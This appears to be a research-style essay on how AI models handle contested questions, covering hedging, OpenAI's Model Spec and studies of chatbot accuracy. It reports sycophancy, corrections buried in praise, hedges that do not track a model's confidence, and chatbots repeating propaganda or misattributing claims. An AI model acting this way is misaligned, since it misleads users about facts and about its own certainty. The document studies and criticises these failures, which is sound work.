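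An assistant's style can also lead people to overrate false answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people put a health question to an AI that gave a false answer. People found the answer more credible when the AI was more conversational, even when it claimed that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. In research summarised in Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent AI that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

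Liao and Sundar also tested ways of restoring doubt. A small icon warning that the information might be incorrect did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, which nearly half of those who had the option did. Some of them were probably suspicious already, so the button may have had less effect than the comparison suggests. General warnings about misinformation lowered belief in true news in several earlier experiments, but the icon result suggests that a standing disclaimer on a chatbot may be more likely to go unnoticed than to make people cynical, at least in a single conversation.

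People may also attribute more confidence to a machine than to a person. *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems* reports seven experiments in which observers consistently judged an AI to be more confident than a human, even when the two behaved identically. An assistant might therefore have to hedge more strongly than a scientist to convey the same doubt, although this would need to be tested directly with hedges.

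### Questions without an answer key

According to the evidence, a clear hedge in the text of a single answer makes people rely on that answer less, whether or not it is right. This helps them when hedges appear mostly in wrong answers, or when a hedge prompts them to look for a better answer.

As in the misinformation experiments, though, the researchers used questions with known answers, mostly medical facts, trivia and film details. The question of whether vaccines cause autism is similar enough for the results to apply. If an assistant hedged when saying that they don't, it would probably lead some users to reject a correct answer, as impersonal hedges did in the medical experiment.

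A hedge that prompts people to check may help them less on the other contested questions. A search about the minimum wage will find economists on both sides, a search about the takeover will lead back to the press release, and no search can settle whether euthanasia should be legal.

Users also bring opinions to contested questions, which few would have about the colour of a cartoon turtle. Someone who opposes a higher minimum wage might take "economists disagree" as permission to keep that view, and a supporter might do the same. Both would rely less on the assistant without having weighed the evidence any better. They also won't see the right answer on the next screen, as participants in the snake plant experiment did, so they may keep their first impression, which the hedge can influence.

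## What are assistants told to do with contested questions, and what do they do?

OpenAI tells its models to follow the evidence on factual questions and to take no side on most moral ones. In tests published in 2026, most models stood by the evidence when someone questioned it directly. But the hedges they used poorly reflected how confident they were, and they often worded corrections so gently that readers missed them.

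### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version gives different rules for factual and moral questions. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, a model should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI's example is whether euthanasia should be legal. Fundamental human rights are an exception, so if a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should clearly answer that slavery is wrong.

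When a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI tells its models to present the strongest arguments for each, and to give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". When there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, the model should answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". For example, if someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should say yes. OpenAI also tells models not to avoid a topic just because it is controversial, on the grounds that refusing to discuss it favours the status quo.

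A model may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not try to persuade the user. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The approved reply is that this contradicts the scientific consensus, but that the assistant isn't there to persuade anyone.

These rules give clear answers for vaccines and euthanasia, but they are harder to apply to the minimum wage. A widely accepted claim may have little evidence behind it. On a purely factual question, the assistant should follow the evidence, but OpenAI does not explain how to weigh acceptance against evidence when a question mixes facts and values.

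Its closest example is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved answer lists some benefits, then some possible harms such as lower investment, and ends with the need to balance revenue, economic impact and social values. It omits how large these effects are and how good the evidence for them is. A similar answer about the minimum wage would treat both sides politely, but the user would not learn which side's factual claims the evidence supports.

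Neutrality is also only a default. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can, for instance, tell the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI sets a stricter rule for ChatGPT, which must not let third parties introduce biases that would stop users from forming informed opinions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

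### When OpenAI wants models to express doubt

A model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The less certain the model is and the more harm a mistake could cause, the more explicit it should be. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

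In this ranking, a model that hedges unnecessarily, such as when it says vaccines do not cause autism, has given only the second-best answer. But the ranking does not show how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a confident answer scores 1 point if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong, and no answer scores 0. If p is the probability that the model is right, a confident answer scores 3p − 2 on average and a hedged one p − 0.5. The model should then answer confidently when it is more than 75% sure, hedge between 50% and 75%, and decline to answer below 50%. If a confident mistake loses 5 points, as it might with the dose of a medicine, the threshold for a confident answer rises to 90%. This is why a model could reasonably hedge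 a medical answer but not an equally uncertain one about football.

The ranking does not apply to the question of whether euthanasia should be legal, because no answer to it can be checked. If a user asks for a model's opinion, OpenAI wants the model to present its reply as subjective, not as uncertain.

By default, models should express doubt in everyday phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them. This default is defensible because, although people interpret such phrases very differently, they also misread percentages. The default would do more harm on questions about the minimum wage, where economists' estimates come with ranges, but OpenAI allows ranges and round numbers for quantities that a model is unsure about.

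The document also considers a user who asks why a company called Acme wants to buy another one. One unacceptable answer states a motive as fact. Another says that Acme never gave a reason, "so it's all just speculation at this point". The approved answer gives the motives that reports have suggested, adds other possible ones, and notes that neither company has confirmed any of them. The answer about speculation may be true, but it gives the user no possible motives to consider. The approved answer acknowledges the same uncertainty and also separates reported motives from guesses.

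OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes do not include the new wording. The October version already had rules that models should correct a false premise gently and be open about what they know and how confident they are, so the update appears to develop them. The rule on factual questions seems to be still in place, because OpenAI quoted it from the "latest" version in a statement for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which appeared twelve days after the update.

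OpenAI also changes how much its models hedge when it updates them. In March 2026 it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant, a model since replaced, would use fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", partly in response to user feedback. Such feedback can show which caveats annoy people, but not which ones the evidence justified.

### Do hedges track a model's confidence?

If a model says "probably" both when it is nearly certain and when it is guessing, the user learns very little from the word. Hedging is faithful when a model's hedges track its internal confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5, and several Qwen and Llama models.

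The researchers estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times. Suppose a model writes that a company "probably" wanted a rival's patents. If 4 of 20 further answers contradict that sentence, the model's confidence in it is 80%. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as confident.

They then averaged each model's confidence across all sentences containing a particular phrase. This allowed the same phrase to express different levels of confidence in different models. For instance, a model might use "perhaps" only when it was 90% confident, which would be odd, but users could learn what it meant.

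The table shows how well these averages predicted the model's confidence when it used the same phrases again, first on new questions from the same dataset and then on other datasets. An error of 0.10 means the prediction was off by 10 percentage points on average. The last column shows how much the averages differed between phrases, as a standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | Error on the same dataset | Error on other datasets | Spread between phrases |
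|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Every model's phrases changed meaning between datasets, GPT-5's by much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But Gemini's phrases all went with nearly the same level of confidence, which made small errors easier to achieve. Such phrases don't help a user tell a firm belief from a guess.

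A phrase's meaning changed partly with the difficulty of the dataset. In 12 of the 13 models, the same phrase clearly tended to accompany lower confidence on datasets where the model made more mistakes. If the same happens in ordinary conversations, "probably" may express more doubt in an answer about a takeover than in one about vaccines.

Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order across datasets, largely because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they left out unhedged sentences, the average correlation between the rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a user may learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

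Liu and Cohan told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, so their results show how models hedge under that instruction. Models may hedge differently when the prompt doesn't mention hedging.

### What happens when a user doubts the science?

Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI forbids this on factual questions, so the facts in an answer should not change with the user's phrasing. If a user says they doubt climate science, a sycophantic model might present the evidence as more evenly divided than it is.

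Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for such a retreat in July 2026 and did not find one. Three small, already old open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) answered questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from users who sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Some questions concerned established facts, and in others the user repeated a common myth.

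On climate change, the three models responded differently to strong scepticism. Llama became more insistent, using nearly three times as many phrases that asserted the scientific consensus. Qwen also asserted the consensus somewhat more, but in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed.

To find out why, Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral's position may therefore have stayed the same only because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. Cheon tried to confirm this explanation by altering Llama's internal activity, but the results were inconclusive.

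The results were different in longer conversations. After five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Mistral became more assertive and Qwen less so. Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated established facts more weakly. These tests used few questions, so they are better evidence that a model's behaviour can change during a conversation than of how much it changes.

Strong scepticism made Llama's rebuttals of climate myths firmer but its rebuttals of vaccine myths slightly weaker. Qwen was more consistent across the two topics. A developer who tested Llama only on climate change would have missed the weaker vaccine rebuttals. Larger and newer models may not have this problem.

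Llama's insistence is better than false balance, but it isn't calibrated either, because the evidence for climate change is the same whoever asks. It might also be the wrong way to talk to a sceptic. In Dries and colleagues' experiment, people whose views clashed with the evidence trusted it more when the source mentioned uncertainty. Cheon's study measured only the models' answers, so it can't show how a real sceptic would react.

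### Corrections that readers miss

In that study, the disputed claim was the subject of the conversation. Models are less reliable at correcting false claims that people mention while asking for something else.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 4, two Qwen 3.5 models, Gemma 4 E4B and Aya Expanse 32B. The two best known, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, now have newer successors. The researchers turned wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions into false statements, for example that sunspots increase every hundred years. They asked the models directly whether each statement was true. In other prompts, a student preparing for an exam mentioned the statement and asked for search terms, or a professor mentioned it and asked for academic papers.

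When the student or professor wanted something else, the models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of their answers. Most models objected less often than when asked about it directly, so they failed to challenge some statements they could recognise as false. They also objected less when the user had found the statement in a textbook than when a friend had mentioned it. Some deference to a textbook is reasonable because it is usually more reliable, but these statements were false in both cases.

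When the models did object, they were usually indirect, for instance describing a statement as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of answers to students and professors, they mixed an objection with praise or partial agreement, usually putting the agreement first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its answers. Answers averaged 46.7 lines, and the objection took up only two or three of those lines.

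The researchers then asked 300 people to rate false statements before and after reading different kinds of answers. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the statement. Even after an explicit refutation, readers rated the statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time in English and 43.8% in German. After an indirect objection, both figures were about 29%.

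Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, the only answers that significantly changed beliefs were those that agreed first and then objected indirectly. The researchers had expected these answers to work badly. The result may be due to chance, since there were on average only 25 people for each language and type of answer, or Chinese speakers may be better at recognising a polite correction.

An indirect objection makes a false statement sound debatable. In OpenAI's ranking it would probably count as a hedged right answer, the second-best outcome. But for many of these readers, it had the same effect as no correction.

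### Neutrality in different languages

A model may also lean one way in English and another in Greek when it writes text meant to be neutral. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) tested 11 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Solar Pro 3, in 16 languages and on 14 political topics. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages for one side, ten for the other and ten meant to be neutral. A simple classifier learned to separate the two sides' arguments, then measured where the neutral passages fell between them.

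The language of the prompt explained 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, mostly in combination with the topic. The choice of model explained 12%, and the topic alone explained the rest. No language leaned strongly in one direction on every topic, so a developer could not fix the problem with a single correction for each language.

But these systematic differences made up only 12% of all the variation. The other 88% was between passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, in response to differently worded prompts. Language therefore explained about 7% of the total and the model a little over 1%. The wording of a request matters far more than either, so one answer is weak evidence of a model's usual position.

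The researchers also used only one translation of each prompt, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the translators' word choices. The classifier's results matched those of human readers only modestly for individual passages, but more closely for topic averages.

The study measured consistency, which is not the same as balance. If a model's neutral passages about immigration shift between English and Greek, at least one version is unbalanced, but the study can't show which. The right balance also may not be the midpoint between two sides. OpenAI wants models to give each view attention in proportion to its support, and the midpoint would be false balance on whether vaccines cause autism.

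A second test compared the passages that models wrote for opposing sides. Another AI judged 14.5% of the pairs to be uneven because the model had helped one side more. Uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, and all 11 models favoured the same side on each. Other AI judges found fewer uneven pairs but agreed on which topics had the most and which side the models favoured.

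The difference between languages may come partly from the texts that models learn from. NPR describes research in *Nature* that found models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the government's control of the Chinese media, and found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A user who asks in Chinese may therefore get a calm, apparently balanced answer that reflects what the government allows people to publish.

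### Two field tests

In August 2026, two organisations published tests of real chatbots within three days of each other, and their conclusions sound contradictory. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported that chatbots did "surprisingly well" against foreign propaganda. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, accused chatbots of "spouting misinformation".

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed that the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions in English. All six chatbots could search the internet.

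NPR names the products but not the models behind them. "ChatGPT" could have meant more than one model at the time, because OpenAI had begun giving paying users GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9 but had not offered it to free users.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR applied a strict standard, counting an answer as successful only if it challenged the story at the start, assessed the story or its sources accurately somewhere, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots were also less likely than ordinary search results to leave a false story completely unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, although Google's debunked most of the stories. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. NPR asked each chatbot only 30 questions, so the test can't reliably distinguish products with close results.

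Some answers expressed appropriate doubt. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that nobody had audited them. This gave the user a specific reason to distrust one figure without suggesting that all reports were unreliable.

Meta AI did worse when the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. As with the exam statements, a reader could easily miss the doubt, and NPR did not count the answer as a success.

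Full Fact asked several AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and claims about wars and supposed royal arguments. Some models repeated misinformation before and after Full Fact published articles about the claims.

These results are compatible, partly because NPR reported a success rate while Full Fact highlighted failures. A chatbot that debunks three-quarters of false stories would still fail on about 50 out of 200. Full Fact's examples show that serious mistakes happen, but not how often.

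The tests also differed in how much reliable information was available. NewsGuard had already investigated every story in the NPR test, and some had been circulating for months. Full Fact asked some of its questions before publishing its checks, when a chatbot might have found little except the false claim. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, found in a working paper that AI tools make more mistakes when unreliable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some models still repeated false claims after Full Fact had published its checks.

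Pictures may be another part of it. NPR's questions were all text, and a chatbot that searches for a written claim may find an article that debunks it. To judge a picture, the chatbot has to recognise that the picture is fake or work out where it came from. A year earlier, Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) had described a similar problem with Google's AI summaries, which misled users about screenshots from at least ten misleading video clips that Full Fact had already checked.

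Results also change over time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot each repeated false claims 40% of the time, compared with 10% for Claude. The models, the false claims and the scoring have all changed since then, so the difference from NPR's results does not measure progress. The title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests that answers may even change from one day to the next. Someone who asks about a new claim before the answer improves may never see the better one.

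## What should an answer to a contested question contain?

An assistant can describe the main views on a contested question, say which of them the evidence favours, or show the user how to check. Each approach has a good argument for it and an obvious weakness. Most of the evidence on how people respond to them comes from news articles, televised debates and classroom lessons, so applying it to assistants involves some guesswork.

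### Describing the views and leaving the judgement to the user

This approach makes most sense when a dispute is about values. An assistant has no special access to the right answer on euthanasia, and a user who hears the best arguments on each side can weigh them by their own values. The approach also lets people with opposing politics use the same assistant, and it limits the damage when the assistant is wrong. OpenAI's rules use it for most moral questions.

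On questions that evidence can answer, the danger is false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that even exact figures do not fully protect readers from false balance. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed.

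The comments gave no information about agreement on the panel beyond what the percentages showed. But when 86% or 93% of the economists accepted a statement, people who had read the comments saw less agreement on the panel than people who had not, and were less likely to think it agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on two statements that divided the economists, one of them about the minimum wage. Quoting both sides therefore seems to do the most harm when one side has little support.

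Koehler also ran three experiments in which people estimated a film's overall score from the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Those who also read an excerpt from the best and the worst review were slightly worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. In one experiment, participants estimated how much the critics agreed in general, and those who had read the excerpts put the agreement about one standard deviation lower. Someone who gets two-sided answers from an assistant about everything might similarly conclude that experts rarely agree, although these experiments didn't test assistants.

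Journalists can mention both views and say how much support each has. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp. Reading a contrarian's view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. This happened whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But estimates did not fall among people who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence, and some of their estimates and beliefs became more accurate.

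Koehler's readers underestimated agreement even though they had exact percentages, but he compared them with people who had seen only the percentages. A statement about the weight of evidence can still leave readers better informed than no statement would, even if an opposing quotation undoes part of the benefit. A plain sentence may also work better than a table that readers have to interpret.

An assistant that cites five studies on one side of a question and one on the other may still need to say which side is stronger, because giving the better-supported side more speakers does not seem to be enough. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly students in Germany, a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The debate made people less willing to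 get vaccinated. Having five advocates of vaccination face one opponent, instead of three against three, did not reliably reduce this effect, even when all of them spoke.

Two other measures did help. Rebutting the opponent's claims reduced the damage most, but explaining false balance to people before the debate also protected their willingness to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine. All the debates involved a false claim about vaccines, so the experiments do not show whether explaining false balance would also make people dismiss genuine disagreements.

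An assistant that only describes views also has to choose which evidence to use. Many assistants search for documents before they answer, and Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Factual Yet One-Sided* how easily this search can tilt an answer. They asked a model 210 questions with no widely accepted answer, after adding one-sided documents to the collection it searched. Human reviewers checked a sample of these documents and found their claims verifiable. Another model then classified each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1).

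The table shows the average score when the added documents made up about 19% of the for-and-against documents on a topic.

| How the model answered | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| From the top five search results | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| From two documents for, two against and one neutral | +0.15 | +0.04 |
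| From the balanced set, with the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Choosing balanced documents helped much more than telling the model to be balanced. But balancing documents this way would be harmful on the question of whether vaccines cause autism. If the top 20 results contained too few documents blaming vaccines, the system would search as far as the fiftieth result to find two, and the model would then write its answer from falsely balanced evidence. An assistant therefore has to decide whether a question is open before it balances the sources.

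### Stating a judgement and giving the grounds

Few users have the time or training to weigh the evidence on vaccines themselves, so an assistant that lists the arguments without giving its judgement leaves out what they most need. On a settled question, that judgement is mostly a report of what specialists have concluded, so Huemer's case for deferring to experts applies to it.

People often underestimate how much specialists agree. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues asked 10,527 people what share of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate. The correct figure was 97%, and the average guess was about 12 points too low. Learning the figure raised people's later estimates by 0.47 standard deviations compared with a control group. Their own belief that climate change is happening rose by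 only 0.06, and their belief that humans cause it by 0.10. Their support for public action did not clearly change.

The message corrected a factual mistake while leaving people to make up their own minds about policy. It changed estimates most among people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned right, probably because they started further from the correct figure. The samples were not representative, and two-thirds of participants had a university degree.

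The evidence is mixed on whether telling people about a consensus on vaccines influences them. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that people who perceive more scientific agreement also support vaccination more, but its experiments did not show that one causes the other. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites a large Czech field study in which information about widespread trust in COVID-19 vaccines increased vaccination. An assistant should report a real consensus because the consensus is relevant and people often underestimate it, but the assistant cannot count on this to change their beliefs.

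The main objection to stating a judgement is that an assistant repeats its mistakes to everyone. Suppose 10,000 people each ask an assistant the same 1,000 questions, and it answers 950 correctly. All 10,000 people get the same wrong answers to the other 50, which makes 500,000 wrong answers in total. If each person instead asked a different adviser who was right 95% of the time, the total would be about the same. But if the advisers made their mistakes independently, about 9,500 people would have the right answer to any given question and could correct the rest.

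On moral questions there may be no mistake to correct, but an assistant's slight lean could still move many people in the same direction. Switching assistants might not help, since the models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested leaned the same way on several topics.

Mistakes are easier to find when an answer gives the grounds for its claims. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) proposes that AI systems follow explicit norms for forming and expressing beliefs. Under these norms, AI systems should show their reasons, say where their claims come from, match their confidence to the evidence, and describe disagreements in a way that those involved would recognise as fair. The proposal is philosophical, and Loi has not tested whether following these norms makes assistants more accurate.

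Loi gives evidence that models can confuse the quality of an argument with who made it. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument 0.36 out of 1 when it appeared under the name of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when the same text appeared under College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored almost the same under both names (0.74 and 0.72). Loi still wants assistants to consider sources, because a source's record and interests matter when nobody can check its claims directly. But an assistant should say separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really said it. A user could then learn that an argument against a higher minimum wage is sound if its figures are right, but the figures come from an employers' association.

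Users may also stop listening when an assistant tells them they are wrong. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studied receptive language, which shows that a speaker has considered the other person's view without necessarily agreeing with it. The study used Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, and replies that said they had. Language models reworded the replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict.

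The 200 people who compared the versions generally preferred the reworded replies and thought the original poster would be more likely to listen to them. Rewording raised the rated quality of human replies by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, but that of model replies by only 0.13, perhaps because the model replies were already more receptive. The researchers did not test whether the people who had asked for advice actually listened.

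Telling a model to be receptive can also change its verdict. Isley and colleagues tested whether models blamed people less when they told their own story than when the same story was in the third person. A score of 0.5 means no overall difference, and a higher score means the model favoured the user. Asking for receptive answers raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote an answer and then reworded it, the scores were only 0.48 and 0.50.

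Deciding on an answer before choosing its tone might also help on contested facts, though the experiment covered only moral advice. But receptive language often includes hedges and points of agreement, which can make a correction easy to miss. On a settled question, it seems safer to acknowledge why someone might believe a false claim and then reject the claim without hedging.

### Teaching the user to check

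An assistant can also teach lateral reading, a technique that professional fact-checkers use. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes it as leaving a website to find out whether someone has already checked the claim, where it came from, and who is behind it. Users keep this skill after the conversation ends and can use it to check the assistant's own claims.

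In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, a trial across an urban school district, students who learned lateral reading became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material. Muth and colleagues combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. The average improvement was 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading had the largest effects. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a modest harm (−0.33) to a very large benefit (1.17).

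A trial with a representative sample of 2,666 German adults had more modest results. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) found small improvements in discernment, some of them too small to distinguish from no effect. Two weeks later, all groups had improved, including the control group, and they no longer clearly differed. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while practice in online searching raised trust in trustworthy ones, so the training did not produce blanket doubt.

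The drawback is that checking takes effort. People often use an assistant to avoid reading several websites, and few always check its answers. Telling them to "do your own research" does not help those who do not know where to look. It seems better for the assistant to do most of the checking and suggest the one further check that could most change the answer. The trials tested teaching people to check for themselves, so the results do not show whether this would work.

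### How likely, and how well supported?

An assistant that states a judgement also has to say how sure it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales for this. Its likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
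| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale describes how well supported a finding is. The panel rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

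Probability and confidence measure different things. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we can say so with very high confidence. We might also estimate a 50% chance that a company bought a rival for its patents, but with very low confidence, because one leaked email could move the estimate to 5% or 95%.

Readers can misunderstand both scales. They tend to read the likelihood terms as less extreme than the IPCC intends, so they may take "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%. They may also assume that "likely" excludes "very likely", although the range for "likely" runs up to 100%. They may read "medium confidence" as a 50% chance, and "low confidence" as a polite way of saying that a claim is false.

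An assistant could keep the distinction without the technical terms by saying that a large rise in the minimum wage would "probably eliminate some jobs, but there are few studies of rises this big". The first half is about the likelihood and the second is about the weakness of the evidence. Readers need the second half because, as Schneider and colleagues found, they seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise.

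### Five parts of a good answer

Taken together, these results suggest that a good answer should tell the user:

- what informed people agree on
- what they dispute, and why
- which side the evidence favours, and how strongly
- what would settle the dispute
- what the user can do in the meantime

The experiments on false balance and expert consensus give the best support for the first and third parts. The reason to explain why people disagree is that contested questions differ. A user who hears only that "people disagree" about euthanasia and vaccines cannot tell that the euthanasia dispute is about values, while the vaccine dispute continues despite strong evidence.

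The case for the last two parts rests mostly on inference. Saying what evidence would settle a dispute shows users when to stop doubting, which might protect them from cynicism. It could also make a later change of mind look like a response to evidence, not a broken promise. Advice about what to do meanwhile should help people who have to act before the evidence is complete, such as a parent with a vaccination appointment next week.

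The five parts of an answer do not need to be the same length. A longer explanation can raise users' trust without good reason, and readers can easily miss a correction in the middle. When the evidence strongly favours one side, the assistant should say so in the first sentence and keep the rest short.

### Do vaccines cause autism?

A corrosive answer might sound modest:

> There's a lot of debate about this. Health agencies say vaccines are safe, but many parents disagree, and scientists have been wrong before. You'll have to decide whom to trust.

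Each statement is defensible, but the answer presents a settled question as open. It treats past scientific mistakes as a reason to doubt this finding, and it gives the user no way to decide whom to trust.

An overconfident answer reaches the right conclusion but claims too much:

> No. Science has proved with absolute certainty that no vaccine could ever cause autism, and anyone who says otherwise is lying.

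No study could justify that certainty, and many people who believe in the link are sincere. A user who notices either exaggeration may start to doubt the accurate part too.

A better answer would be:

> No, the evidence does not show that vaccines cause autism. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 newer studies in November 2025 and again found no support for a causal link. A 2026 study of 2.5 million children found no higher risk after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. No study can rule out an extremely small effect, but studies this large give good reason to doubt a substantial one. Some politicians still blame vaccines, but their claims aren't new evidence. Several large, careful studies finding more autism among vaccinated children would be a reason to reconsider. If you're deciding about your own child, a doctor can explain the risks of the vaccine and of the diseases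 it prevents.

This answer mentions the political dispute without quoting a politician's claim beside the committee's finding. It also limits the remaining doubt to whether an extremely small effect exists, so a reader cannot easily mistake that doubt for evidence of a link.

### Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs?

On this question, a corrosive answer turns real disagreement into distrust:

> Nobody really knows. Economists can find a study to support whatever they want, and most of them have a political agenda.

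An overconfident answer relies on one mechanism and ignores the other:

> Yes. If you make workers more expensive, employers hire fewer of them. That's basic economics.

Saying that research has shown there is no effect would be equally overconfident. A better answer would explain what the effect depends on:

> It depends on how large the increase is and where it happens. A high enough minimum wage would reduce employment, but economists disagree about moderate increases. Higher wages give employers a reason to hire fewer people. But where a few employers hold pay down, a moderate increase can leave employment unchanged or even raise it. I expect a small increase from a low level to have little effect on jobs, and I'd worry more about a large one. Studies that follow jobs and working hours in similar areas for several years would help narrow the disagreement. If you tell me the place and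 the proposed wage, I can look for recent estimates. But how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay depends on your values, so estimates alone can't settle it.

On the minimum wage, the assistant can present both sides at similar length, because economists have been divided. In the poll that Koehler used, now more than ten years old, 38% of the panel agreed that raising the US federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. An assistant that cites such a poll should give its date and replace it with newer evidence when it can. It should also give the range of estimates for the increase the user has in mind.

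### Euthanasia and the takeover

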